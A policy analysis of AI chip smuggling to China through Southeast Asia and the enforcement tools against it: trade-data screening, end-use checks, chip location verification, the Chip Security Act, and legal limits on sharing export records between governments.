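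A clause like this weakens the sovereignty objection, because a government that has agreed to align its controls can't easily complain that Washington is imposing them. But the clause binds only the government and not exporters, so a customs officer in Kuala Lumpur still needs a Malaysian statute or order, such as the July 2025 permit rule, to refuse a shipment. That rule came three months before the agreement, so it can't have resulted from the clause.

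Critics can also say that a promise made under the threat of tariffs isn't freely given. It may not last either, since a government that aligned its controls to get a lower tariff has less reason to keep them aligned if the tariff changes.

### The arguments on each side

American officials argue that the controls on China mean little if another country lets controlled chips pass freely. Most of the alleged routes in the US prosecutions run through Southeast Asia, and the schemes relied on local companies that US agents could not easily inspect. The prosecutions are good evidence that chips are being diverted, but weaker evidence for the choice of these five countries, since investigators find smuggling where they look for it and none of the main cases concerns Brazil.

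Transit countries first assert their sovereignty. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong of Singapore said in November 2026, "We do not enforce America's export controls", adding that he did not want companies to use Singapore to get around them. *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong Pei Ting, 2026) reports that the prime minister said the two governments were working on a way for America to "do its own enforcement". Singapore's officers would then not be involved, but US officials would still need Singapore's permission to work there.

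The lack of a UN mandate is part of the same argument. The UN Security Council can bind every member state, and Singapore and Hong Kong both enforce its sanctions, but it has not restricted AI chips for China, and China could veto any attempt to do so. Security Council Resolution 1540 requires states to control goods related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, including in transit. BIS has argued that advanced chips could help China develop nuclear weapons, but the resolution is mainly about keeping such weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups, so applying it to a commercial data centre in Shanghai would be a stretch.

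Without a mandate, transit countries have no duty to help, but they can choose to, as Malaysia's permit rule shows. The United States can also still refuse to sell.

The trade costs are easier to measure. Data centres made up 43.9% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, and industry sources told Teoh that about half the country's data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Bankers said about half the financing deals for new projects had stalled even before BIS published the rule. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) puts data centre and cloud investment at 123.5 billion ringgit for the first nine months of the year. But most of the worry seems to be about the limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies, and a government could crack down on smuggled servers without affecting that business.

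A more practical objection is that transit countries have limited customs capacity. Lawrence Wong said Singapore does not have full information on where the chips end up, and customs codes do little to help a transit officer spot them. US agencies could help by sharing serial numbers or the names of suspect buyers. Countries that raise this objection are therefore partly asking for help, and the objection is weaker if they get that help and still do nothing.

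### Results of pressure and assistance so far

AsiaOne reports that Malaysia introduced its permit rule after pressure from the United States, and the airport seizure in October relied partly on that rule. Singapore's government, by contrast, says its fraud investigation did not begin at any other country's request, although it began at a time of intense American interest in chips passing through Singapore.

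The November rule is too new to judge by results, and so far governments have mostly responded with statements and reviews. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said the country would look more closely at data centres because it did not want to become a transshipment hub (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). Malaysia asked Washington to clarify the rule and planned to tell 117 approved data centre projects to comply (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). On 6 December its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, called the matter worrying but under control, and two ministers are to assess the impact (Malaysiakini, *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions*, 2026).

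Pressure can also make cooperation harder. Singapore published its complaint about the lack of American help on 12 November, while Teo was in Washington for talks. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*, reports that both sides agreed to keep talking. Four days later, BIS announced that Singapore would need licences. Singapore has asked for evidence for more than a year and may resent being classed as a diversion risk, but it has responded by seeking better terms rather than ending cooperation.

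Direct requests for help have drawn less publicity and, in at least one case, produced useful evidence. Malaysia's prime minister said in November that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request about Megaspeed. In Indonesia, officials raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier in 2026, after the FBI asked for help. They found unused server racks without their graphics processors, which suggests that nobody had ever installed the chips there. The raid required Indonesian officers acting under Indonesian law, and it produced evidence that no export filing could have provided, although it did not reveal where the chips had gone.

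## Finding diverted chips through trade records and inspections

Indonesian officers found the empty server racks because the FBI had already identified the company. Investigators often don't have such a lead. Buyers far outnumber inspectors, so analysts first try to narrow the search using trade statistics, shipping records and Chinese procurement notices.

### Mirror statistics

Goods that cross a border usually leave two customs records, one on each side. Mirror statistics compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports of the same goods. If both countries recorded everything honestly, the totals would roughly agree.

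Economists had generally put the gaps down to measurement error until Fisman and Wei (2004), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, linked them to taxes. They compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China in 1998 with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong. For each six-digit HS code, they calculated:

$$\text{gap} = \ln(\text{exports Hong Kong recorded}) - \ln(\text{imports China recorded})$$

If Hong Kong recorded $120 million of a product and China recorded $100 million, the gap is ln(1.2), or about 0.18. Logarithms put large and small trades on the same scale. Fisman and Wei compared the gap with the Chinese tariff and value-added tax on each of 1,663 products, and found that it was about 3% larger for each extra percentage point of tax.

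The evidence of evasion is that the gaps were larger for heavily taxed goods. Clerical errors and late shipments also cause gaps, but there is no obvious reason why those gaps would be larger when taxes are higher. The average gap alone would have shown no sign of evasion. It was negative, meaning that China recorded more than Hong Kong did. Fisman and Wei think this happened because Chinese customs had counted some goods that were only passing through Hong Kong.

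Their test for misclassification uses the fact that an importer who wants to mislabel goods needs a similar product with a lower tax. Fisman and Wei treated products under the same four-digit heading as similar, and added the average tax on them to the equation:

$$\text{gap} = \alpha + \beta_1(\text{tax on the product}) + \beta_2(\text{average tax on similar products}) + \text{error}$$

If importers mislabel goods, β₂ should be negative, because a lower tax on similar products gives them more reason to move goods out of the correct code. The estimates ranged from −3 to −4.6. When Fisman and Wei compared quantities instead of dollars, a product's own tax had no clear effect by itself. Once they included the tax on similar products, the two taxes had about equal and opposite effects. Most of the missing goods had apparently gone through customs under another code.

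In 1996, for example, the gap was 64% higher for the most heavily taxed furniture in a category than for the least taxed. After China made its furniture taxes uniform in 1997, the difference shrank to about 3%.

### Innocent causes of a gap

| Cause | What happens | What an analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
| Re-exports | The exporting country names a trading hub as the destination, while the final importer names the country of origin | Leave out goods that mostly pass through hubs |
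| Timing | Goods leave in December and arrive in January | Compare longer periods |
| Valuation | Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values usually don't | Allow for freight, or compare quantities |
| Differing codes | Two customs services put the same board under different headings | Compare broader groups of codes |
| Differing units | One side counts pieces and the other weighs them | Compare values |

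Re-exports are the biggest problem in using trade records to find diverted AI chips, since many of the alleged routes run through trading hubs. In Fisman and Wei's data, Hong Kong's re-exports to China were more than five times its direct exports. *Pattern Recognition of Aluminium Arbitrage in Global Trade Data* (2025) calls the distortion from re-exports the "Rotterdam Effect", after the port whose transit traffic inflates Dutch trade figures.

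Mirror statistics can still show large shifts in trade. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026) used satellite images to measure Russian shipping and checked the results against the records of Russia's trading partners. After the break in Russian trade, the value recorded by Pacific partners rose by about 54%, while the value recorded by western partners fell by about 36%. But the partners' records don't include the Russian port, and China, South Korea and Japan don't report the mode of transport, so the Pacific figures mix sea cargo with rail, road and pipeline trade.

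A rougher check compares a country's recorded exports with what it can produce. According to *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026), China's recorded imports of crude oil from Malaysia rose from about 0.2 million barrels a day in 2019 to 1.1 million in 2023, more than Malaysia produces. Traders had relabelled Iranian oil as Malaysian.

### Why the method works less well for AI chips

Customs data have exposed chip shipments to Russia. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) cites a Nikkei Asia analysis that found more than $570 million in US chips going from China to Russia in 2022, up from $51 million a year earlier. Nearly all of that trade was suspect, so analysts could learn a lot from the total alone.

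Fisman and Wei's test requires similar products with different tax rates and different customs codes. For AI chips going to China, the licence requirement would have to take the place of the tax. But the control covers only some of the products within a code. Nvidia's fastest racks and ordinary database servers both fall under 8471.50, so if an exporter declares one as the other, the six-digit trade statistics don't change.

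The country columns are unreliable too. China is supposed to record imports by country of origin, even when they pass through a third country. A server built in Taiwan and smuggled through Malaysia could appear in Chinese statistics as an ordinary import from Taiwan. The comparison also works only if the two records are independent, because if both customs services copy the same false invoice, their records will match.

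Customs services could learn more by comparing individual shipments instead of published totals, but confidentiality laws limit how far they can pool their data.

### What C4ADS found in shipping and procurement records

C4ADS, a research non-profit in Washington, looks for restricted chips by name in individual records. In September 2026, it reported 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025 (C4ADS, 2026). The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for about $1.7 million.

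C4ADS traced the firms involved by combining Southeast Asian trade data on the shipments with Chinese government records of the purchases and company registrations. Chinese public institutions publish many of their tenders and contracts, and some of these name the exact chip. In one example from C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a state-owned telecommunications institute bought four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. In another, Shanghai Maritime University issued a tender for two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards for the remote control of a container terminal, but had not yet awarded the contract. Restricted chips were often a few lines in a large order for many products.

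These records are good evidence that Chinese institutions can still get restricted chips, but weaker evidence of smuggling, because a contract doesn't show when or how a chip entered China. A dealer could have imported an A100 legally before October 2022, or an A800 before BIS restricted that model a year later. The 56 chips may therefore include old stock. The shipping records are more direct evidence of smuggling, since they show goods moving after the controls began.

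C4ADS believes its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips named in the documents and its procurement search covered about six months. The search is also more likely to find careless or unworried exporters, such as those who write "H100" on a shipping record. It would miss the pallets described as "adapter modules" in Operation Gatekeeper.

Other searches of procurement records have produced similar results on a larger scale. C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 documents for a New York Times investigation in 2024. Costello (2026), of the corporate-data firm WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records and traced a network of 374 companies. Many of the notices named Nvidia products openly. Selling the chips inside China doesn't break Chinese law, which makes naming them less risky. Costello concludes that the controls caused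 friction and shortages but did not cut off the Chinese military.

### Estimates of total smuggling

The 50 shipments that C4ADS found would contain roughly 450 chips, assuming a price of about $30,000 per chip. Estimates of the total number of diverted chips are about a thousand times higher.

Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Working from press reports about Chinese dealers, they multiplied a range for the number of dealers by a range for how many chips each one sold. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several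 sellers could be advertising the same chips, or chips they only hope to obtain.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives a newer estimate, which covers 2024 and 2025. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power), with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all AI computing power in China.

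Epoch estimated the total in two ways. From the export side, it added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, with a central guess that about a quarter is detected. The median result was 530,000. From the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers by sales per dealer, much as CNAS had done, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. That gave a median of 700,000.

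The following table uses Epoch's comparison of the estimates. The ChinaTalk figures come from Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at that publication.

| Estimate | Years covered | Median number of chips | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000–772,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 191,000–1,012,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 211,000–1,086,000 |

These three estimates share inputs, so they don't independently confirm one another. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its dealer model from CNAS. Some of the same cases also appear on both sides of Epoch's calculation.

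Two sets of allegations, the Super Micro case and Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on the export side. The Megaspeed figure is based on the difference between at least 136,000 processors the company imported and about 86,000 that Nvidia counted at its sites. Epoch allowed for the possibility that none of the missing processors had reached China, but prosecutors have since alleged that some Megaspeed servers did.

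Epoch's estimate depends even more on the share of smuggling that is detected, which nobody has measured. Epoch based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80%, while a note gives 10% to 60%. With the same evidence, a detection rate of 10% implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80%. Epoch is "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000 H100-equivalents, which seems too confident because the lower end of its export-side estimate is 180,000. The evidence still makes it likely that hundreds of thousands of chips have been smuggled, far more than public shipping records show.

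### Why most flagged shipments are innocent

Smuggled chips are hard to find even with a good screening system, because enough chips to matter a great deal to China can travel in a tiny share of the world's shipments.

Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 shipments are diverted, and that a screen flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. These numbers are invented, and a real screen would probably do worse.

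| | Diverted | Innocent | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All consignments | 100 | 99,900 | |
| Flagged by one screen | 90 | 1,998 | About 4% |
| Flagged by two independent screens | 81 | About 40 | About 67% |

The first screen is rarely wrong about any one consignment, but 1,998 of its 2,088 flags are false alarms because there are almost a thousand innocent consignments for every diverted one. If investigators apply a second, equally accurate screen to the flagged consignments, it keeps 81 of the 90 diverted ones and only about 40 of the innocent ones, so about two in three of the remaining flags are right. However, using both screens lets 19 diverted consignments through instead of 10.

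The calculation assumes that the two screens' errors are independent. If both look for vague descriptions on the export declaration, both will flag an honest exporter who describes the goods carelessly. In the extreme case, the second screen flags the same consignments as the first, and the share of correct flags stays at 4%. If the second screen clears only half of the false alarms and still catches 81 diverted consignments, the share rises to just 7.5%.

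A useful second screen therefore needs a different kind of evidence, because buying the same shipping data from another vendor would add very little. If a shipment's description looks suspicious, an investigator could check who paid for the goods or whether the buyer has enough electricity to run them.

Investigators can also start with a riskier group of consignments. If 1,000 of the 100,000 consignments were diverted instead of 100, about 31% of those flagged by a single screen would be diverted. This is a reason to concentrate on large server orders from new companies, although investigators will then miss smugglers who use established companies.

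### End-use checks

The 2,088 flags from one screen would be more than BIS could inspect in a year. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 records 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, covering all kinds of controlled goods. In 54 of them, officials looked into the buyer before BIS decided on a licence, and the other 1,786 took place after shipment. Export control officers based at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the checks.

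BIS also detained 705 shipments and seized 232 that year. It doesn't say how many of the checks concerned AI chips or how many found a problem, so the total measures only how much checking the officers did.

Grunewald and Fist counted only six of these officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia in 2025, and report that Chinese law and an agreement with Beijing limit what BIS can investigate inside China. BIS reports a "major ramp-up" in enforcement staff in 2026. In CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, puts federal spending on policing export controls at $122 million for 2025. The company at the centre of the first Super Micro indictment allegedly bought servers worth about 20 times that amount.

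An inspection also shows only what is in the building that day, and the Super Micro defendants allegedly prepared replica servers for one inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether machines work and check labels for tampering. For stronger proof, inspectors could verify a powered-on chip's identity using the secret cryptographic key built into it, which a fake label can't reproduce. Video inspections would be cheaper, but a company could show the inspector AI-generated footage.

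Avellar and Grunewald also suggest random return requests. BIS would pick a few serial numbers and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. If an owner has diverted a fraction *f* of its chips and BIS asks for *n* of them, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is about:

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If an owner has diverted half its chips, BIS has a 97% chance of detecting the diversion by requesting five chips at random. If only a tenth are missing, BIS needs to request 22 for a 90% chance. Data centres already replace faulty processors, so removing a few more for inspection shouldn't be much of a burden. But BIS would need a registry of who owns each chip, and the embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

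### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

Another option is to use the chip itself to verify its location. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server times the reply. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay gives its maximum distance from the server.

The limit comes from the speed of light. As Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, explain, signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, or roughly 200,000 kilometres per second. Every kilometre between server and chip adds about 10 microseconds to the round trip, so the greatest possible distance is:

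$$d_{\max} = \frac{200{,}000\ \text{km/s} \times \text{round-trip time}}{2}$$

If a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It could be in Singapore or southern Malaysia, but not in China, whose nearest province, Hainan, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore.

A slow reply is much less informative. A chip in Malaysia might take 40 milliseconds to answer because the network is busy, but a signal could also reach southern China and return in that time. Whoever runs the check must set a time limit that chips in their declared location can meet even when the network is slow. Each extra millisecond allowed adds about 100 kilometres of uncertainty.

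This is why a steady connection matters. In simulations by Rajaraman and colleagues, the allowance needed on an ordinary 5G network was about 39 milliseconds, or 3,900 kilometres, which is too much to tell Malaysia from China. A 5G service designed for short delays cut it to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 kilometres. The simulations used one device on an otherwise empty network. The design also puts a radio inside the chip's package, so it wouldn't help with chips already on the market.

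The simpler internet-based approach is closer to use. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rough prototype has worked on H100s and that Nvidia is developing its own version, to appear first on its newer Blackwell chips. They estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

#### The blind spot before installation

A chip can respond to a location check only when it is installed, switched on and connected to a network. Such checks would not have located the Gatekeeper chips while they sat in a New Jersey warehouse, or Super Micro's servers while a logistics firm allegedly repacked them for China.

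Location checks could still reveal a problem after delivery. If the exporter registers each chip and its expected location, a chip that hasn't responded within a few months of delivery is worth investigating. Chips kept as spares or waiting on delayed building projects also don't respond, so this screen, like others, produces false alarms. It is at least fairly independent of customs paperwork, since a false description on an export form can't make a chip respond from Malaysia if it is somewhere else.

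#### Objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, said in March 2026 that mandatory tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who supports the proposed mandate, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Although the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account, the H100 prototype makes it plausible.

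The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that location features could give attackers a new way into the chips. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the mandate, replies that delay-based checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. Both could be right, because a timed reply reveals little beyond a chip's identity and rough distance, but the software that sends it could have flaws. The security objection is stronger against designs that can also switch a chip off. Rajaraman and colleagues propose a chip that stops computing if it fails to renew its permission, so an attacker or a network failure could shut down a data centre.

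### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make such checks mandatory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version would give the commerce secretary up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips, so that officials could verify whether anyone had diverted them.

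The Chip Security Act may not lead to chip tracking, although people often describe it as a chip-tracking bill. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists delay-based checks as one permitted mechanism, alongside periodic on-site audits, periodic certifications by companies headquartered in the United States, and other methods that the secretary approves. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the March version still leaves the choice to the Commerce Department, and that "periodic" audits need not be random. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the criticism seems sound, since an owner who knows when inspectors are coming has time to prepare.

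Congressional leaders have attached the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported on the plan in July. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The same day, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Scott's committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. In May 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

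Negotiators released the final text of the defence bill, which included the Chip Security Act, on 8 December, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The House Rules Committee was due to consider the bill the next day, before final votes in both chambers. As of 9 December 2026, the bill was not yet law.

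## What enforcement agencies share across borders, and the legal limits

The export filing for a server and the import declaration at its destination describe the same shipment, but officials rarely see both. To compare them, one government has to give the other a record it normally keeps confidential. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that tracing chips held by a foreign company may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because investigators would need the company's records and possibly access to its buildings.

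### Kinds of information

| Kind | Example from a chip case | Main users | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typology | Smugglers put new labels over the manufacturer's before export | Any agency or company | Train staff and design checks |
| Risk indicator | A new company orders more servers than it could power | Customs officers, banks, sellers | Choose which shipments or customers to examine |
| Name of a suspect company | A firm that may be buying for someone else | Licensing officers, customs officers, investigators | Question, inspect or stop a transaction |
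| Shipment record | An export filing or air waybill | Customs analysts, investigators | Trace a box or compare two declarations |
| Evidence fit for court | Certified bank records | Prosecutors, courts | Prove a charge |
| Enforcement outcome | A seizure, a conviction or closure without action | All of the above | Raise or lower the risk rating of a company |

A typology describes how people carry out a kind of violation, without names or case details, so agencies can share it fairly freely. But some methods are so unusual that describing them identifies the case. For example, anyone who follows chip smuggling would connect a warehouse full of replica servers with Super Micro.

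A company's name can be more sensitive than its shipping records. If the name leaks, suppliers may drop an innocent company on suspicion alone, while a guilty one gains time to move the chips.

A customs officer can open a box based on an emailed invoice, but a court deciding whether to accept that invoice as evidence will want to know where it came from and whether anyone altered it. Prosecutors therefore often ask for a document again through a formal channel after their investigators have seen it.

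### The Export Enforcement Five

The United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom formed the Export Enforcement Five (E5) in June 2023. According to BIS's *Five Eyes Partners Agree to Formalize Cooperation on Export Control Enforcement* (2023), they agreed to exchange information on violations and trends in illicit procurement, and to run joint investigations.

The group's published results all concern Russia. In BIS's *Joint Statement on the Second Annual Export Enforcement Five Conference* (2024), the five governments say that exchanging information on "mutual targets" led to seizures of goods they believed Russia or its front companies were buying. They also tell one another about new sanctions and Entity List additions. The statement doesn't give the number of seizures, so it is hard to judge how much the group added to what its members were already doing.

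The E5 does not appear to have published anything about AI chips bound for China, though its members may well discuss them in private. Its founding commitment covered export-control evasion in general, and BIS's *‘Export Enforcement Five’ Governments Reaffirm Commitment to Robust Export Control Enforcement* (2024) describes the work on Russia as the foundation for enforcing export controls "more broadly". Lokmat Times reported that David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, told Congress in early 2026 that stopping diversion was his office's priority.

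Even if the E5 does cover chips, it excludes Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Taiwan, which all figure in known cases. Canada, the stated destination of the "adapter" shipments in Operation Gatekeeper, is a member.

*Export Enforcement*, BIS's review of its work in 2024, describes a Disruptive Technology Protection Network with Japan and South Korea for exchanging enforcement information. That year BIS also signed separate agreements on law enforcement cooperation and information sharing with Australia, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland. The network is probably more relevant to AI chip exports than the E5, since the similarly named American strike force works on China as well as Russia and Iran. But these agreements also leave out the Southeast Asian countries on most of the alleged routes.

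Ten countries, including the United States, Japan and Britain, signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026. Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) describes it as a commitment to work together to protect sensitive technology in AI supply chains. A political declaration like this can encourage officials to cooperate, but it doesn't normally give them legal authority to release confidential files.

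### Exchanges between customs services

Customs services exchange most of their case information under customs mutual assistance agreements, of which the United States has more than 80. Many agreements follow a model text from the World Customs Organization (WCO). A service can ask another whether an invoice is genuine, for example, or whether goods that left one country arrived in the other. A service can also send a warning without being asked. The service that receives a request can refuse it on grounds such as sovereignty or security, and can usually postpone its answer to protect an investigation.

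These agreements work best when someone has made a false customs declaration, because that is an offence almost everywhere. Customs services seldom publish the results of individual requests, so outsiders cannot tell how often the requests help in chip cases.

Some governments exchange trade data in bulk. US Homeland Security investigators use a system called DARTTS to look for anomalies in trade and financial records. The Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Act; Systems of Records* allows the department to share the data, for customs enforcement, with foreign governments that have signed trade-data agreements. An analyst with both countries' records can compare them for a single sale, as is done with national totals in mirror statistics, and ask why the value or description changed between export and import. But investigators built the programme mainly to find money laundering, and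 most of the partner countries are in Latin America.

The WCO's Customs Enforcement Network reaches many more countries but holds less detail. Its main database collects seizure reports without the names of people or companies, which is enough to study trends but not to trace a suspect. Officers can use CENcomm, a separate messaging tool, to exchange live warnings during joint operations.

The WCO also has a Strategic Trade Control Enforcement programme, which trains customs officers to recognise controlled goods. In 2014 the WCO launched Operation Cosmo, its first worldwide operation against trafficking in such goods. For AI chips, the training may matter more than the databases, because an officer who can't tell an H100 baseboard from an ordinary circuit board has no reason to send a query.

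### Evidence for court

Prosecutors who need foreign evidence for a trial usually rely on a mutual legal assistance treaty. They send a request through a central authority, which in the United States is the Justice Department. Officials in the other country then use their own legal powers to get bank records, search a building or take sworn testimony, and certify the results for the requesting country's court. The process often takes months, which is too slow to stop a shipment that is about to leave.

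Under many treaties, a country can refuse a request for evidence if the conduct would not be a crime under its own law. Breaking a chip control that exists only in American law might not be a crime there, but deceiving a supplier or a customs officer usually would be. The false statements in these cases are therefore useful for getting evidence from abroad as well as for proving intent.

Malaysia has had a treaty with the United States since 2009. Hong Kong suspended its agreement with the United States in 2020, after the United States pulled out of their extradition agreement.

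Police can also help each other informally, as Indonesian officers did when they raided Megaspeed's local office after the FBI asked. A company can also hand over many of its own commercial records voluntarily, without a government request. Singapore wanted US help in getting Super Micro to cooperate, which suggests that the obstacle was at least partly the company's reluctance, not only the secrecy of government files.

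### Notices of refused licences

The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), notify one another of refused licences. This helps licensing officers find out whether another country has already turned a buyer down. Members report refusals individually for the more sensitive dual-use goods, normally within 30 to 60 days, and in twice-yearly summaries for the rest. A refusal doesn't bind the other members, but a member that approves an essentially identical sale of sensitive goods within three years is expected to tell the others.

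The Wassenaar Arrangement's system for reporting export refusals is a poor fit for AI chips. Members report refusals for goods on the arrangement's own list, and the US performance limits in 3A090 go beyond that list. Russia's membership may make other members reluctant to share details, and Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan are not members.

European Union members have stricter duties to one another under the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation. Before approving an export, a national authority must check whether another member state refused an essentially identical transaction in the previous three years. If one did, the authority must consult that state, and if it still approves the export, it must explain its decision to the other members and the European Commission. The Dutch authority, for example, should learn of a recent German refusal before it approves the same sale.

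The regulation also created an Enforcement Coordination Mechanism, in which licensing and enforcement officials exchange information on detecting and prosecuting illegal exports. It allows exchanges with countries outside the EU where appropriate. However, notices about refused licences are useful only when someone has applied for a licence, which most of the alleged chip smugglers did not do.

### Confidentiality of US export filings

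Congress made export declarations confidential in *Public Law 96-275* (1980). The current 13 U.S.C. 301(g) exempts them from "public disclosure" unless the commerce secretary determines that the exemption would be against the national interest. The provision doesn't mention foreign governments, and a confidential message to a foreign customs service may not count as public disclosure.

The Census Bureau's rules are stricter. Under the eCFR's *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information*, federal employees may not disclose a filing to anyone outside the authorised agencies, though they may give the exporter or its agent the information that party supplied. The commerce secretary or a delegate can make an exception in the national interest and attach safeguards. An official who discloses a filing without authority can face civil penalties.

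Agencies that can see the filings may use them to investigate export violations and to analyse threats to US and international security, including potential violations of "foreign criminal laws". That wording gives an American official a legitimate reason to examine a filing when a foreign government asks about it, but does not by itself allow the official to send it abroad. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Data Confidentiality Notice* (2009), even other US agencies must protect the data and use it only for approved purposes, typically statistics or enforcing US export laws, whereas a foreign customs officer would usually be enforcing another country's law.

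Exporters and their agents may not give the official export filing to a foreign person or government for any purpose. The Census Bureau restated this in *Disclosure of Electronic Export Information (EEI) to Foreign Entities and Foreign Governments* (2022), after several months in which more foreign governments had asked for copies. Exporters may instead provide an invoice, a commercial loading document, or the Internal Transaction Number (ITN), which the US system issues when it accepts a filing. The bureau also supplies an official letter explaining why they can't share the filing.

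Keeping export filings secret protects legitimate exporters, because the filings contain prices and customer names that competitors would like to see. This is a good reason to withhold them from the public, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a customs service that has promised to keep them confidential.

### Licence and investigation records

A different law, the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), covers what BIS learns from licence applications and investigations. Its *Enforcement* section requires BIS to withhold this information from the public unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. The protection also covers the licences themselves and classification requests.

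ECRA requires federal enforcement agencies to share relevant information with one another, subject to the protection of sources and methods. It also allows case-by-case sharing with other federal agencies. In *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act*, the Department of Justice had similarly concluded that the secrecy clause in an earlier export law did not stop the Commerce Department from giving information to federal law enforcement and intelligence agencies.

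Neither the duty nor the case-by-case permission extends to foreign governments. By contrast, the U.S. Code's *Exemption from disclosure* section on American investment abroad expressly lets officials share information important to national security with allied and partner governments, subject to confidentiality requirements.

ECRA probably doesn't prohibit sharing information with foreign governments, although it doesn't explicitly authorize it. The law's list of protected information includes material "furnished in connection with any international agreement", so Congress evidently expected some exchanges, and BIS has signed agreements to carry them out. But ECRA gives officials less explicit authority to answer a foreign request than the investment law does, and officials who are unsure of their authority will often send nothing.

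### Grand jury secrecy and personal data

A federal grand jury is a panel of citizens that hears a prosecutor's evidence in private and decides whether to bring charges. Rule 6(e) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure bars jurors, prosecutors and court staff from disclosing what happens in its proceedings, but witnesses can generally talk about their own testimony.

US prosecutors may show grand jury material to foreign officials whose help they need to enforce US criminal law, such as Malaysian police assisting an American case. This exception doesn't cover a Malaysian case that needs American evidence, but the US government can ask a judge to authorise disclosure if a foreign court or prosecutor wants the material for an official criminal investigation. Another exception to grand jury secrecy covers grave threats, such as terrorism and sabotage, but would rarely apply to chip smuggling.

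An ordinary invoice generally doesn't become secret just because a grand jury later obtained a copy, though courts differ on how grand jury secrecy applies to documents. If investigators get the same invoice from the company, they can often share that copy without revealing what the grand jury is examining.

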